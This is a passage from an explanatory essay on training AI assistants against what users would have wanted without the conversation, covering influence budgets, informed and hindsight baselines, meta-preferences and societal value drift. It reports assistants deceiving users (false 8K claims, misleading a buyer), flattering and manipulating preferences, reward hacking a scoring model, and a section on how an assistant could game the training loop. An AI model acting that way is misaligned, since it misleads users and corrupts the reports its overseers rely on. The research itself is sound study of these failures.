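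The developer must also decide what counts as delicate. If she counts all of the user's beliefs as delicate, the assistant gets no credit for the benefits of teaching him anything. If she counts only his wants, the assistant can still change them by misleading him, and it will get credit in the simulation for whatever his false beliefs lead him to do.

### Limits on how far the user may move

A developer can also set a limit that no amount of reward can buy off. The strictest version is the *constrained real-time reward* that Carroll and colleagues propose in their 2024 paper:

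maximise E[ Σₜ Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_H−1 | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H−1 | π_noop)

The system may please the person as she is at each moment, as long as her cognitive state develops exactly as it would have without the system. This would stop an assistant from pushing Derek into becoming a poet. But in most of the paper's examples, the best policy the constraint allows is to do nothing. An assistant could hardly satisfy the constraint at all, because a cognitive state includes beliefs, and telling a user that his train doesn't run on Sundays changes what he believes.

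Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, allow some influence. They measure how far the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π are from her expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

where d is some measure of distance. They then set an *influence budget* B for the whole period and a cap δ_max for every step:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for all t

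This could catch small changes that add up, as when the woman loses a tenth of a point of willingness to make up in each conversation. If the baseline starts before the first conversation, the gap is 0.1 after the first, 0.2 after the second, and so on. The running total of these gaps is 4.5 after nine conversations and 5.5 after ten. With a budget of 5, the tenth conversation exceeds it, although it reduced her willingness no more than the first did.

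Under these formulas, a lasting shift counts again at every later step, so it uses less of the budget if it happens near the end of the period, and a system would have a reason to delay it. δ_max limits the person's total distance from the baseline, not the speed of change as Kanwal and Tran describe it, so she could move the full distance in a single step. And because Δ compares averages, a policy that is equally likely to push someone two points up or two points down would use none of the budget.

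Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline policy open, but suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for an educational system. They also propose a separate rule for facts, which requires that the expected error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not increase. This rule could catch some lies that a preference baseline misses, such as a false claim that a product is safe. The scheme is a sketch without experiments, and they leave the distance measure and the size of the budget to future work.

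### The closest training experiments

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained an assistant on what its users would have wanted without the conversation. The closest work differs in one way or another:

- Some researchers score the assistant against a goal set in advance. Wang and colleagues, for instance, gave the simulated user the reference answer to the task as her goal. A goal that can't change makes the shift term zero by design.
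- Naous and colleagues used simulated users' own ratings as the reward, with no baseline.
- Sahbane (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, applied path-specific objectives to deception, but in two simple games.

The nearest equivalent for a language model concerns beliefs. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had one model play a seller who tries to get a buyer, played by another model, to visit a house. The seller knows the true features of the house. A separate model estimates what the buyer believes about them before and after the conversation, and the score for deception is

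(buyer's error after − buyer's error before) / number of the seller's turns

The simulated buyer hears about the house only from the seller, so his beliefs before the conversation are also the beliefs he would have had without it. The researchers trained a model with eight billion parameters to keep this deception score low. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the developer's instruction-tuned version of the same model. Its reward for the sales task was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Ordinary fine-tuning on filtered dialogues lowered deception to 0.25 with almost no drop in task reward.

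Abdulhai and colleagues compared this error-based score with four others, including one that counts any change in the buyer's beliefs, true or false. When 20 people rated 60 of the dialogues, their judgements correlated at 0.79 with the error-based score and 0.74 with the one that counts any change. The error-based score can distinguish informing from misleading because it compares the buyer's beliefs with the facts about the house. No comparable facts establish what a person should want, so a preference baseline can show that an assistant changed what someone wants but not whether it misled her.

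### A training loop for an assistant

The parts for such a training procedure exist separately. The following is a proposal for combining them, which nobody has tested as a whole.

1. **Record what the user wants.** Each simulated user starts with a private description of her wants, beliefs and mood. Before the assistant writes anything, the program saves a copy of her.
2. **Hold several conversations from the same start.** After each reply, the simulated user updates her wants using only what has happened so far.
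3. **Write down the outcome.** A separate program lists the plain facts, including the results of any tools the assistant used. For outcome B, the list might be that no message exists and that the user plans to wait for her brother to call.
4. **Score the outcome twice.** The user as she is at the end gives one score. The saved copy, after a simulated evening without the assistant, gives the other. Since that evening could go in several ways, the program runs it repeatedly and averages the scores.
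5. **Update the assistant.** The program combines the two scores, compares each conversation with the average for the group, and makes the replies from the better ones more likely.

Suppose that of four conversations with the woman, two end in outcome A and two in outcome B. If only the score after the conversation counts, B is a point above the group average of 8 and A is a point below it, so training favours B and discourages A. If the two scores are weighted equally, A totals 14 and B totals 13, so training favours A, which is half a point above the average of 13.5.

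This loop gives a conversation of eight exchanges a single total, so the developer can't tell which reply deserved the credit. The developer could score each reply separately, using a method from *MONA* (2025). The method trains an agent only on the reward for the present step, plus an overseer's estimate of how much that step improves future prospects. The agent gains nothing from a long plan unless the overseer approves of the individual steps. For an assistant, the overseer could judge each reply by the wants recorded at the start, though a single persuasive reply could still sway the overseer.

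With real users, the developer can't repeat a conversation from the same start or consult a saved copy. She would need a model to score the outcome against the answer the user gave beforehand.

### How an assistant could game the loop

The record of what the user wants is an obvious target for manipulation. Suppose the program makes it after the first exchange, and the assistant's first reply asks whether the woman mainly wants to sort things out with her brother or to stop feeling guilty. If she chooses the second, outcome B scores well under the baseline too. Kanwal and Tran point out that small differences in wording can shape an answer. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. The loop therefore makes the record before the assistant says anything.

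Even then, the assistant can affect what the user says at the start of the next conversation. If it ends this one by telling her to come back whenever she feels guilty, she may open the next by asking for reassurance, and the program will record that as what she wants. Scoring each conversation separately doesn't directly reward this influence. But a developer who tests several versions for months and keeps the one with the best average score may select for it, as population-based training did in the simulated news service.

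The description of the outcome can pass the assistant's influence on to the saved copy. Giving the copy the transcript exposes it to the same flattery that changed the user. A closing summary such as "you have decided to protect your time" could have a similar effect. A bare list of facts is safer, but it leaves out legitimate reasons. If the assistant found out that the brother had asked for some time alone, the description has to include that to show why waiting was the right choice.

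The scoring model has weaknesses of its own. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model talked to simulated patients, writing up to four replies per conversation. Its score from the reward model rose throughout training, while its results on MindEval, a separate test, improved at first and then declined. The model had learned habits that the reward model scored highly, such as asking several questions at once. Scoring by the baseline preferences wouldn't prevent this, because the scoring model could give the same habits high scores whichever preferences it was applying.

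Simulated users also tend to be too cooperative. If the saved copy is as easy to please as the user at the end, it will give outcome B a generous score and make the shift look small. To check this, the developer could recruit real users with similar requests, randomly choose some who don't get the conversation, and ask them to rate a description of each outcome. If they give outcome B an average of 4 and the simulated copies give it 6.5, a weight of 1 on the baseline is too low.

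## When the conversation improves what the user wants

The main objection to scoring an assistant by what the user would have wanted anyway is that it gives no credit for changing what people want, even though teachers, therapists and good friends do much of their work this way. This counterfactual baseline stops an assistant from earning points by talking a user out of apologizing, but it also stops a tutor from earning points by making a pupil enjoy algebra.

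Suppose a pupil wants to pass her algebra exam and never study algebra again. One tutor helps her pass, and she would rate this result 7 out of 10 both by her preferences after the tutoring and by those she would have had without it. Another tutor helps her pass and makes her like the subject so much that she signs up for an advanced course. She rates this result 9 by her new preferences, but she would rate it 6 by those she would have had without the tutor, because the course adds a year of algebra she wouldn't have wanted. A score based only on her preferences without tutoring would therefore rank the first tutor higher.

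Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose. Schools try to teach tolerance and self-control, and public health campaigns treat the wish to smoke as partly a product of addiction and misinformation. Carroll and colleagues add that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

A strict baseline can penalize an assistant for being honest. Suppose a man asks an assistant to order a cheap heater for his daughter's room. Without the conversation, he would rate buying it 8 and buying a more expensive one 5. In one version, the assistant tells him that the manufacturer has recalled the cheap heater because its plug can catch fire. In the other, the cheap heater is safe, but the assistant hints that a caring father wouldn't try to save money on his daughter. Either way, he buys the more expensive heater and rates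 the purchase 8.

In both versions, the score after the conversation is 8, the baseline score is 5, and the shift term is 3. No weighting of the two scores can distinguish the warning from the sales pitch, just as the numbers can't distinguish Bob from Diana. An assistant that orders the recalled heater without warning the user scores 8 by the baseline, three points more than the assistant that gave the warning.

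### The facts without the persuasion

The developer could instead ask what the man would have wanted if he had known the facts but hadn't heard the persuasion. Carroll and colleagues mention a version of this, in which the person's evaluation under correct beliefs scores every step. With this *informed baseline*, the two conversations come apart:

| Score for buying the dearer heater | Without the conversation | With the facts only | After the conversation |
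|---|---|---|---|
| Honest warning | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Sales pitch | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The shift term now has two parts:

shift term = (informed − baseline) + (after − informed)

The first part is the effect of the facts, and the second is the effect of everything else. For the warning, the facts account for 3 points and everything else for 0, while for the pitch it is the reverse. Scoring by the middle column also stops rewarding the assistant for staying silent, because a man who knows about the plug would give the recalled heater a very low score.

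To fill in that column, the developer has to extract the facts from the conversation. One program could list the factual claims in the transcript, and another could check them against sources the assistant doesn't control, such as a register of recalled products. A saved copy of the simulated user would then read only the list and rate the purchase. With real people, the developer could randomly assign some to the conversation, some to the list and some to neither.

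True statements can still mislead if the speaker picks them selectively. A seller could mention every real complaint about the cheap heater and leave out identical complaints about the more expensive one, much as the chatbot in the book-shopping experiment attached its caveats to the unsponsored titles. The list should therefore contain what anyone choosing a heater would need to know, whether or not it came up in the conversation. Someone other than the company selling the heaters should decide what that is.

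Philosophers have taken the idea much further. Carroll and colleagues cite Richard Brandt's description of an ideal observer as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind", and Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to aim for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. In a DR-MDP, both are forms of *privileged reward*, in which one chosen cognitive state θ* scores everything:

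E[ Rθ*(s₀, a₀, s₁) + Rθ*(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + Rθ*(s_H−1, a_H−1, s_H) ]

Nobody has ever been in the ideal state, so a developer can't collect ratings from people in it. She has to imagine it, and her own values will affect what she imagines. Even a well-chosen θ* can favour changing people in ways they will hate. If the developer privileges the Derek who longs to be a poet, the best policy is again to push him into a life that makes him miserable.

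The informed baseline also has a more ordinary limit. The IT manager who smokes has already heard from his doctor about his blood pressure, and more facts won't help him much. If an assistant helps him stop wanting cigarettes, it will probably do so through encouragement and practice, which this baseline excludes by design.

Some knowledge can't go on a list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines a transformative experience as one through which a person learns what it is like, which she couldn't have known otherwise, and which also changes her core preferences or goals. Falling in love for the first time is one example. A developer can't tell someone what she would learn from such an experience and then ask what she wants.

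### Letting the later self judge

Perhaps the person who has been through the change should judge it, because she knows what it was like. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a practical form of this idea, in which users rate the assistant after they learn how things turned out.

Researchers trained small language models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a larger model played a customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer couldn't see the products' features, so it had to ask about them. When the customer compared conversations immediately after they ended, training raised the ratings but made the purchases worse. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In the hindsight version, the larger model also simulated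 the purchase, so the customer found out whether the product met the requirement before giving feedback.

A rating at the end of a conversation depends partly on a forecast of how the purchase will go, and the assistant can raise the rating by making that forecast more optimistic. A rating given in hindsight is based on the outcome instead. Liang and colleagues show that the AI can even simulate this outcome itself, as long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by praising the product to the user.

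They then recruited 200 people, who chose questions to ask and read prepared answers from one of two assistants. The participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Buyers could then return the item. True utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

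| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows how little the immediate ratings were worth, since people liked the two assistants about equally.

However, the researchers told participants what to want, and that requirement never changed. The theory also gives the user one fixed set of preferences. The experiment therefore shows that hindsight corrects false expectations, but it doesn't test what happens when wants change. In the heater case, hindsight would expose an assistant that kept quiet about the plug, but not the sales pitch, because a man who has come to believe that caring fathers pay more may be just as pleased with his purchase a year later. When preferences can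 change, rating in hindsight is a form of final reward, which lets influenced Bob approve of how he was influenced.

A developer could combine the two ideas by simulating the outcome and then scoring it by the wants the user had recorded beforehand. This would catch both the false booking confirmation, which a preference baseline misses, and the advice that talked the user out of his trip. It still wouldn't give the second tutor any credit.

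Policymakers have a similar problem when they nudge people towards saving or healthier food. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) discusses the test of whether a policy makes people better off by their own judgement. An earlier version, *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony* (Sunstein and Paul, 2024), gives two reasons for using this test. It respects people's judgement, and it may promote their welfare, since they are in a unique position to know whether a choice made them better off.

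But Paul and Sunstein argue that the test has no single answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy either way. Someone who becomes a parent may be glad she did, and she might have been equally glad if she hadn't. Either choice would then pass the test if she were asked afterwards. They think comparing how well each life goes might settle some cases, but it may be impossible to measure such different lives on one scale.

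Manipulation makes the difficulty worse. Waiting a week and hearing the other side would help the woman who missed her brother's birthday dinner if she was just angry, but it wouldn't help someone whose conversation had also changed how she reflects. Influenced Bob can think the matter over for a month, but he will still judge evidence by a conspiracy theorist's standards.

### Giving weight to earlier and later selves

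According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects to Paul and Sunstein's test on these grounds and suggests asking for agreement both before and after a nudge. The pitch would fail if the man would have objected to it before the conversation. Unfortunately, Diana's exercise would also fail, because she doesn't want nudges when she's tired.

In his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes a more flexible rule for people making decisions about their own lives. They should maximise a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Applied to Bob, with weight *w* on his natural self and 1 − *w* on his influenced self, the scores per step are

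leave him alone: 10w − 100(1 − w)

show conspiracy content: −100w + 100(1 − w)

Leaving him alone scores higher when *w* is above 20/31, or about 0.65. Using only the counterfactual baseline is equivalent to setting *w* to 1, and using an ordinary rating after the conversation is equivalent to setting it to 0. Pettigrew's weights represent how much each self should count, unlike the weights in natural shifts reward, which are probabilities.

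This gives a legitimate change some credit without letting the later self's preferences determine the whole score. But Diana's numbers are identical to Bob's, so anyone who wants the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone has to use different weights in the two cases. The whole judgement about which change was acceptable would then be made in choosing the weights.

Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's framework makes significant progress, but raise two further difficulties. A person who chooses new weights at every decision can end up with contradictory plans, even if the weights are reasonable. It is also unclear how to separate the weights from the values, since natural Bob's −100 may already include his opinion of how much a happy conspiracy theorist should count. Paul did not find the framework convincing. She has argued that people can't choose rationally between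 staying as they are and becoming someone else, because the choice changes the values they would use to make it.

### Asking users which changes they welcome

The developer wouldn't have to guess the weights if users said in advance how they would like to change. A preference about one's own preferences is a *meta-preference*. The pupil may dislike algebra but wish she liked it. If she said so before the first lesson, the developer could add two points for the change, and the second tutor would win 8 to 7.

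A DR-MDP can't state such wishes directly, because each reward function scores what happens in the world and doesn't score changes in the person. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that reward functions can also evaluate the move from one cognitive state to another. The reward for a step would then look like this:

Rθ₀(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)

With that extension, Diana could welcome becoming energetic and Bob could object to becoming a conspiracy theorist, even if they scored everything else identically. This is an advantage over the previous proposals because the information that distinguishes the two cases comes from Diana and Bob themselves.

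It also suits people whose wants conflict. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. The IT manager wants a cigarette now, but he may also think of himself as someone who is quitting. It is better to ask him which of the two he would like the assistant to strengthen than to ask what he wants.

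People already make arrangements like this with one another. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people set rules for themselves and try to enforce them, and Carroll and colleagues note that people often turn to someone else for help. An AI assistant could give this help, and it could commit to a plan more firmly than a person can if the user can't switch it off.

That proviso is worrying because Alice's request that the assistant refuse her unhealthy food and her later order to ignore that request are both meta-preferences, and they conflict. If the assistant always follows the later one, the first was worth very little, but if it always follows the earlier one, she is stuck with it even after good news from her doctor. A waiting period might be a fair compromise for fast food. She could cancel the rule today, and the change would take effect tomorrow morning. But that wouldn't help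 much with a decision she has to make tonight.

The user would also have to say how the assistant may change her, as well as which changes she welcomes. "Help me worry less" would permit the assistant to soothe Alice about her health until she stopped trying to eat well. Few people will specify all this carefully, and they can't list changes they haven't thought of. An assistant that talks to a user every day can also influence her meta-preferences, so the developer would again need a record from before the conversations, or an estimate of what she would have said without them.

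### Changes that every self accepts

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that doesn't require anyone to choose between selves. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if every reachable version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction:

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Here EUθ(π) is policy π's expected total score when θ judges every step. The full objective, *ParetoUD*, also requires that no other policy on this list be better for one self without being worse for another. *ParetoUD* never compares one self's scores with another's, so the scores don't need a common scale.

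The paper's example of a case where ParetoUD works is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. The Taylor who becomes a cook would rather be a cook, and the Taylor who becomes a teacher would rather be a teacher, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst result. ParetoUD therefore allows the AI to encourage either career, though it gives no guidance on which.

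In most cases, at least one version of the user objects. Natural Bob objects to conspiracy content and tired Diana objects to nudges, so in both cases only doing nothing passes. Any encouragement for Derek to write poetry fails because the version of him who would hate writing it objects. Even the honest warning about the heater could fail, because the man who hasn't heard about the plug would prefer the cheap heater.

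The number of vetoes also grows with the power of the system, because every self the system could produce counts as reachable, even one that only a terrible policy would produce. If an assistant is persuasive enough to turn a user into a fanatic, that fanatical self can veto teaching her algebra. Adding an ideally informed self to the list doesn't loosen the rule, because it only adds another veto.

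ParetoUD isn't always cautious, either. In the example of the man who drinks too little water, it permits the AI to frighten him about dehydration, even though this leaves him anxious. It probably does so because each of his selves prefers him to drink more, while the anxious self's anxiety counts equally against every policy and so doesn't affect the comparison.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the objective is very conservative. They suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. That advice may be sensible for a system that could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it would also rule out many ordinary teachers.

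### How the change came about

All these replies compare a person's preferences at different times. Another approach examines how the preferences changed. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts on this approach, argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) opens the series by defending the claim that human values are malleable. Scoring assistants by users' initial preferences risks preventing legitimate changes.

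Ammann judges whether a change in values is legitimate by how it happened, not by whether the new values are good. Daniel, for instance, finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it and gradually comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only after a cult that venerates it uses coercive persuasion and drugs on her. Both end up with the same harmless preference, yet most people would object to what happened to Elsa. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel directed the process and could have stopped at any point.

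This explains the heater case better than the ratings do. The man can check the recall notice and still decide to buy the cheap heater, whereas the hint about caring fathers works best if he doesn't notice it. This account also credits the second tutor, if the pupil chose the lessons and could have dropped them.

Legitimacy can still be a matter of degree. A third person in the series, Finley, comes to love jazz because a recommender keeps suggesting videos about it. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to love jazz either, and the company running the recommender may have wanted to increase viewing time. Much of what people pick up from AI assistants probably resembles this case. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point for a theory and expects it to need more work.

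A developer could turn the idea into questions about the transcript. Did the user ask for help with changing? Did the assistant make clear what it was trying to do? Did it mention the best reasons on the other side, and did it stop when the user asked? Each is easier to answer than what the user would have wanted without the conversation. But an assistant trained on such a list might learn to ask "Shall I go on?" before every attempt to persuade. The list would also miss some influence, since Shen and colleagues found that signs of manipulation in a transcript were a poor guide to how far people had shifted. It would work better alongside an estimate of the shift than as a replacement for one.

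### When there was no settled want

A deeper objection is that the user may not have had a preference to change. Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research suggesting that people often form their preferences on the spot. The same person may pick one of two options when choosing between them but put a higher price on the other. After choosing, people tend to value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less, mostly when they were unsure beforehand. On this view, someone who asks an assistant whether to give up the piano may be forming her preference during the conversation, so there may be no earlier one to recover.

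The best reply is that the counterfactual baseline doesn't require the user to have had a preference before the conversation. The baseline is what she would have come to want without the conversation, and she would have formed some preference while talking to her sister or lying awake. If she could have formed either of two preferences, the baseline should include both.

Suppose that without the assistant, the user would be equally likely to end the evening wanting to keep playing or wanting to stop. In either case, she would rate the choice she wanted 8 and the other 4, so the baseline score is 6 whichever she chooses. If she rates the conversation 8 when the assistant makes up her mind for her and 6 when it leaves her undecided, ordinary training rewards the assistant for steering her. Scoring by the baseline doesn't reward it for pushing her towards either choice.

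The drawback of the reply is that the baseline also gives the assistant no credit for helping her decide well. For undecided users, a developer would have to rely more on accurate facts and a fair process.

Some preferences are also more settled than others. Kanwal and Tran describe values such as security and benevolence as relatively persistent, while immediate wants change with hunger or stress. The woman with the piano may have no fixed opinion about Tuesday's lesson but a long-standing wish to finish what she starts. Scoring by the more stable preferences would make the baseline firmer, but it could hold her to an idea of herself that she has outgrown.

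### When everyone has an assistant

If assistants hold many people to their old values, the values of a whole society may change more slowly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied this possibility at Google DeepMind with a mathematical model and simulations of 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. In the simplest version, the person's values V and the assistant's picture of them M change at these rates:

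change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

E stands for the values that suit current conditions, and w is how quickly people adapt to them. The assistant learns about its user at rate λ. Because it learns from the past, its picture of her is always slightly out of date, and it pulls her back towards that picture with strength α.

When E moves at a steady speed v, the person ends up trailing behind it by

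v(α + λ) / (λw)

With the simulations' default values of 0.1 for α and λ and 0.05 for w, she trails by 40 times the distance E moves in one step. Without the assistant's pull, she would trail by 20 times that distance. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, a stronger pull always makes the overall result worse.

She may also not notice, because the distance between her values and the assistant's picture of them settles at v/λ however strong the pull is. In the model, people keep using an assistant as long as it seems to understand them, so they keep trusting it while both fall behind. After a sudden large change in E, simulated people with a strongly pulling assistant stayed badly adapted and kept using it heavily, while those with a weakly pulling one recovered quickly. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap* and show that sycophancy makes it harder to escape.

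They link the result to Pettigrew's weighted average. An assistant that learns only from what its user used to value gives all the weight to her past selves and none to her future ones. They propose weakening the pull and updating the picture faster when the user falls behind. In the model, the assistant can measure how far behind she is, but a real assistant would need some substitute for E, and whoever supplied it would be deciding how people ought to change.

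The model also assumes that E always moves in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, for instance if a society stops protecting human rights. They also acknowledge that an assistant that holds people to their earlier values might then do some good. The results come from equations rather than observations of people, so they identify a risk but don't show how large it is.

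A counterfactual baseline would avoid the simplest form of this problem. Without her assistant, the woman in the model would follow E more closely, so scoring by what she would then have wanted gives the assistant no reason to hold her back. But in a further version of the model, the conditions themselves partly follow what people value. E then moves at the speed

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

where v is now the speed at which outside forces alone would move it, and κ is how quickly institutions respond to people's values. If κ equals w, E moves at half the outside speed without the assistants' pull, and at a third of it when α equals λ. Tomašev and colleagues call this *double stagnation*, because people and institutions slow each other down.

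Researchers can't detect this slowdown from a single user's baseline. If one woman gave up her assistant, everyone around her would still have theirs, and the norms she lives by would keep changing at the slower rate. To measure the slowdown, researchers would have to compare whole communities, such as towns where people began using assistants in different years.
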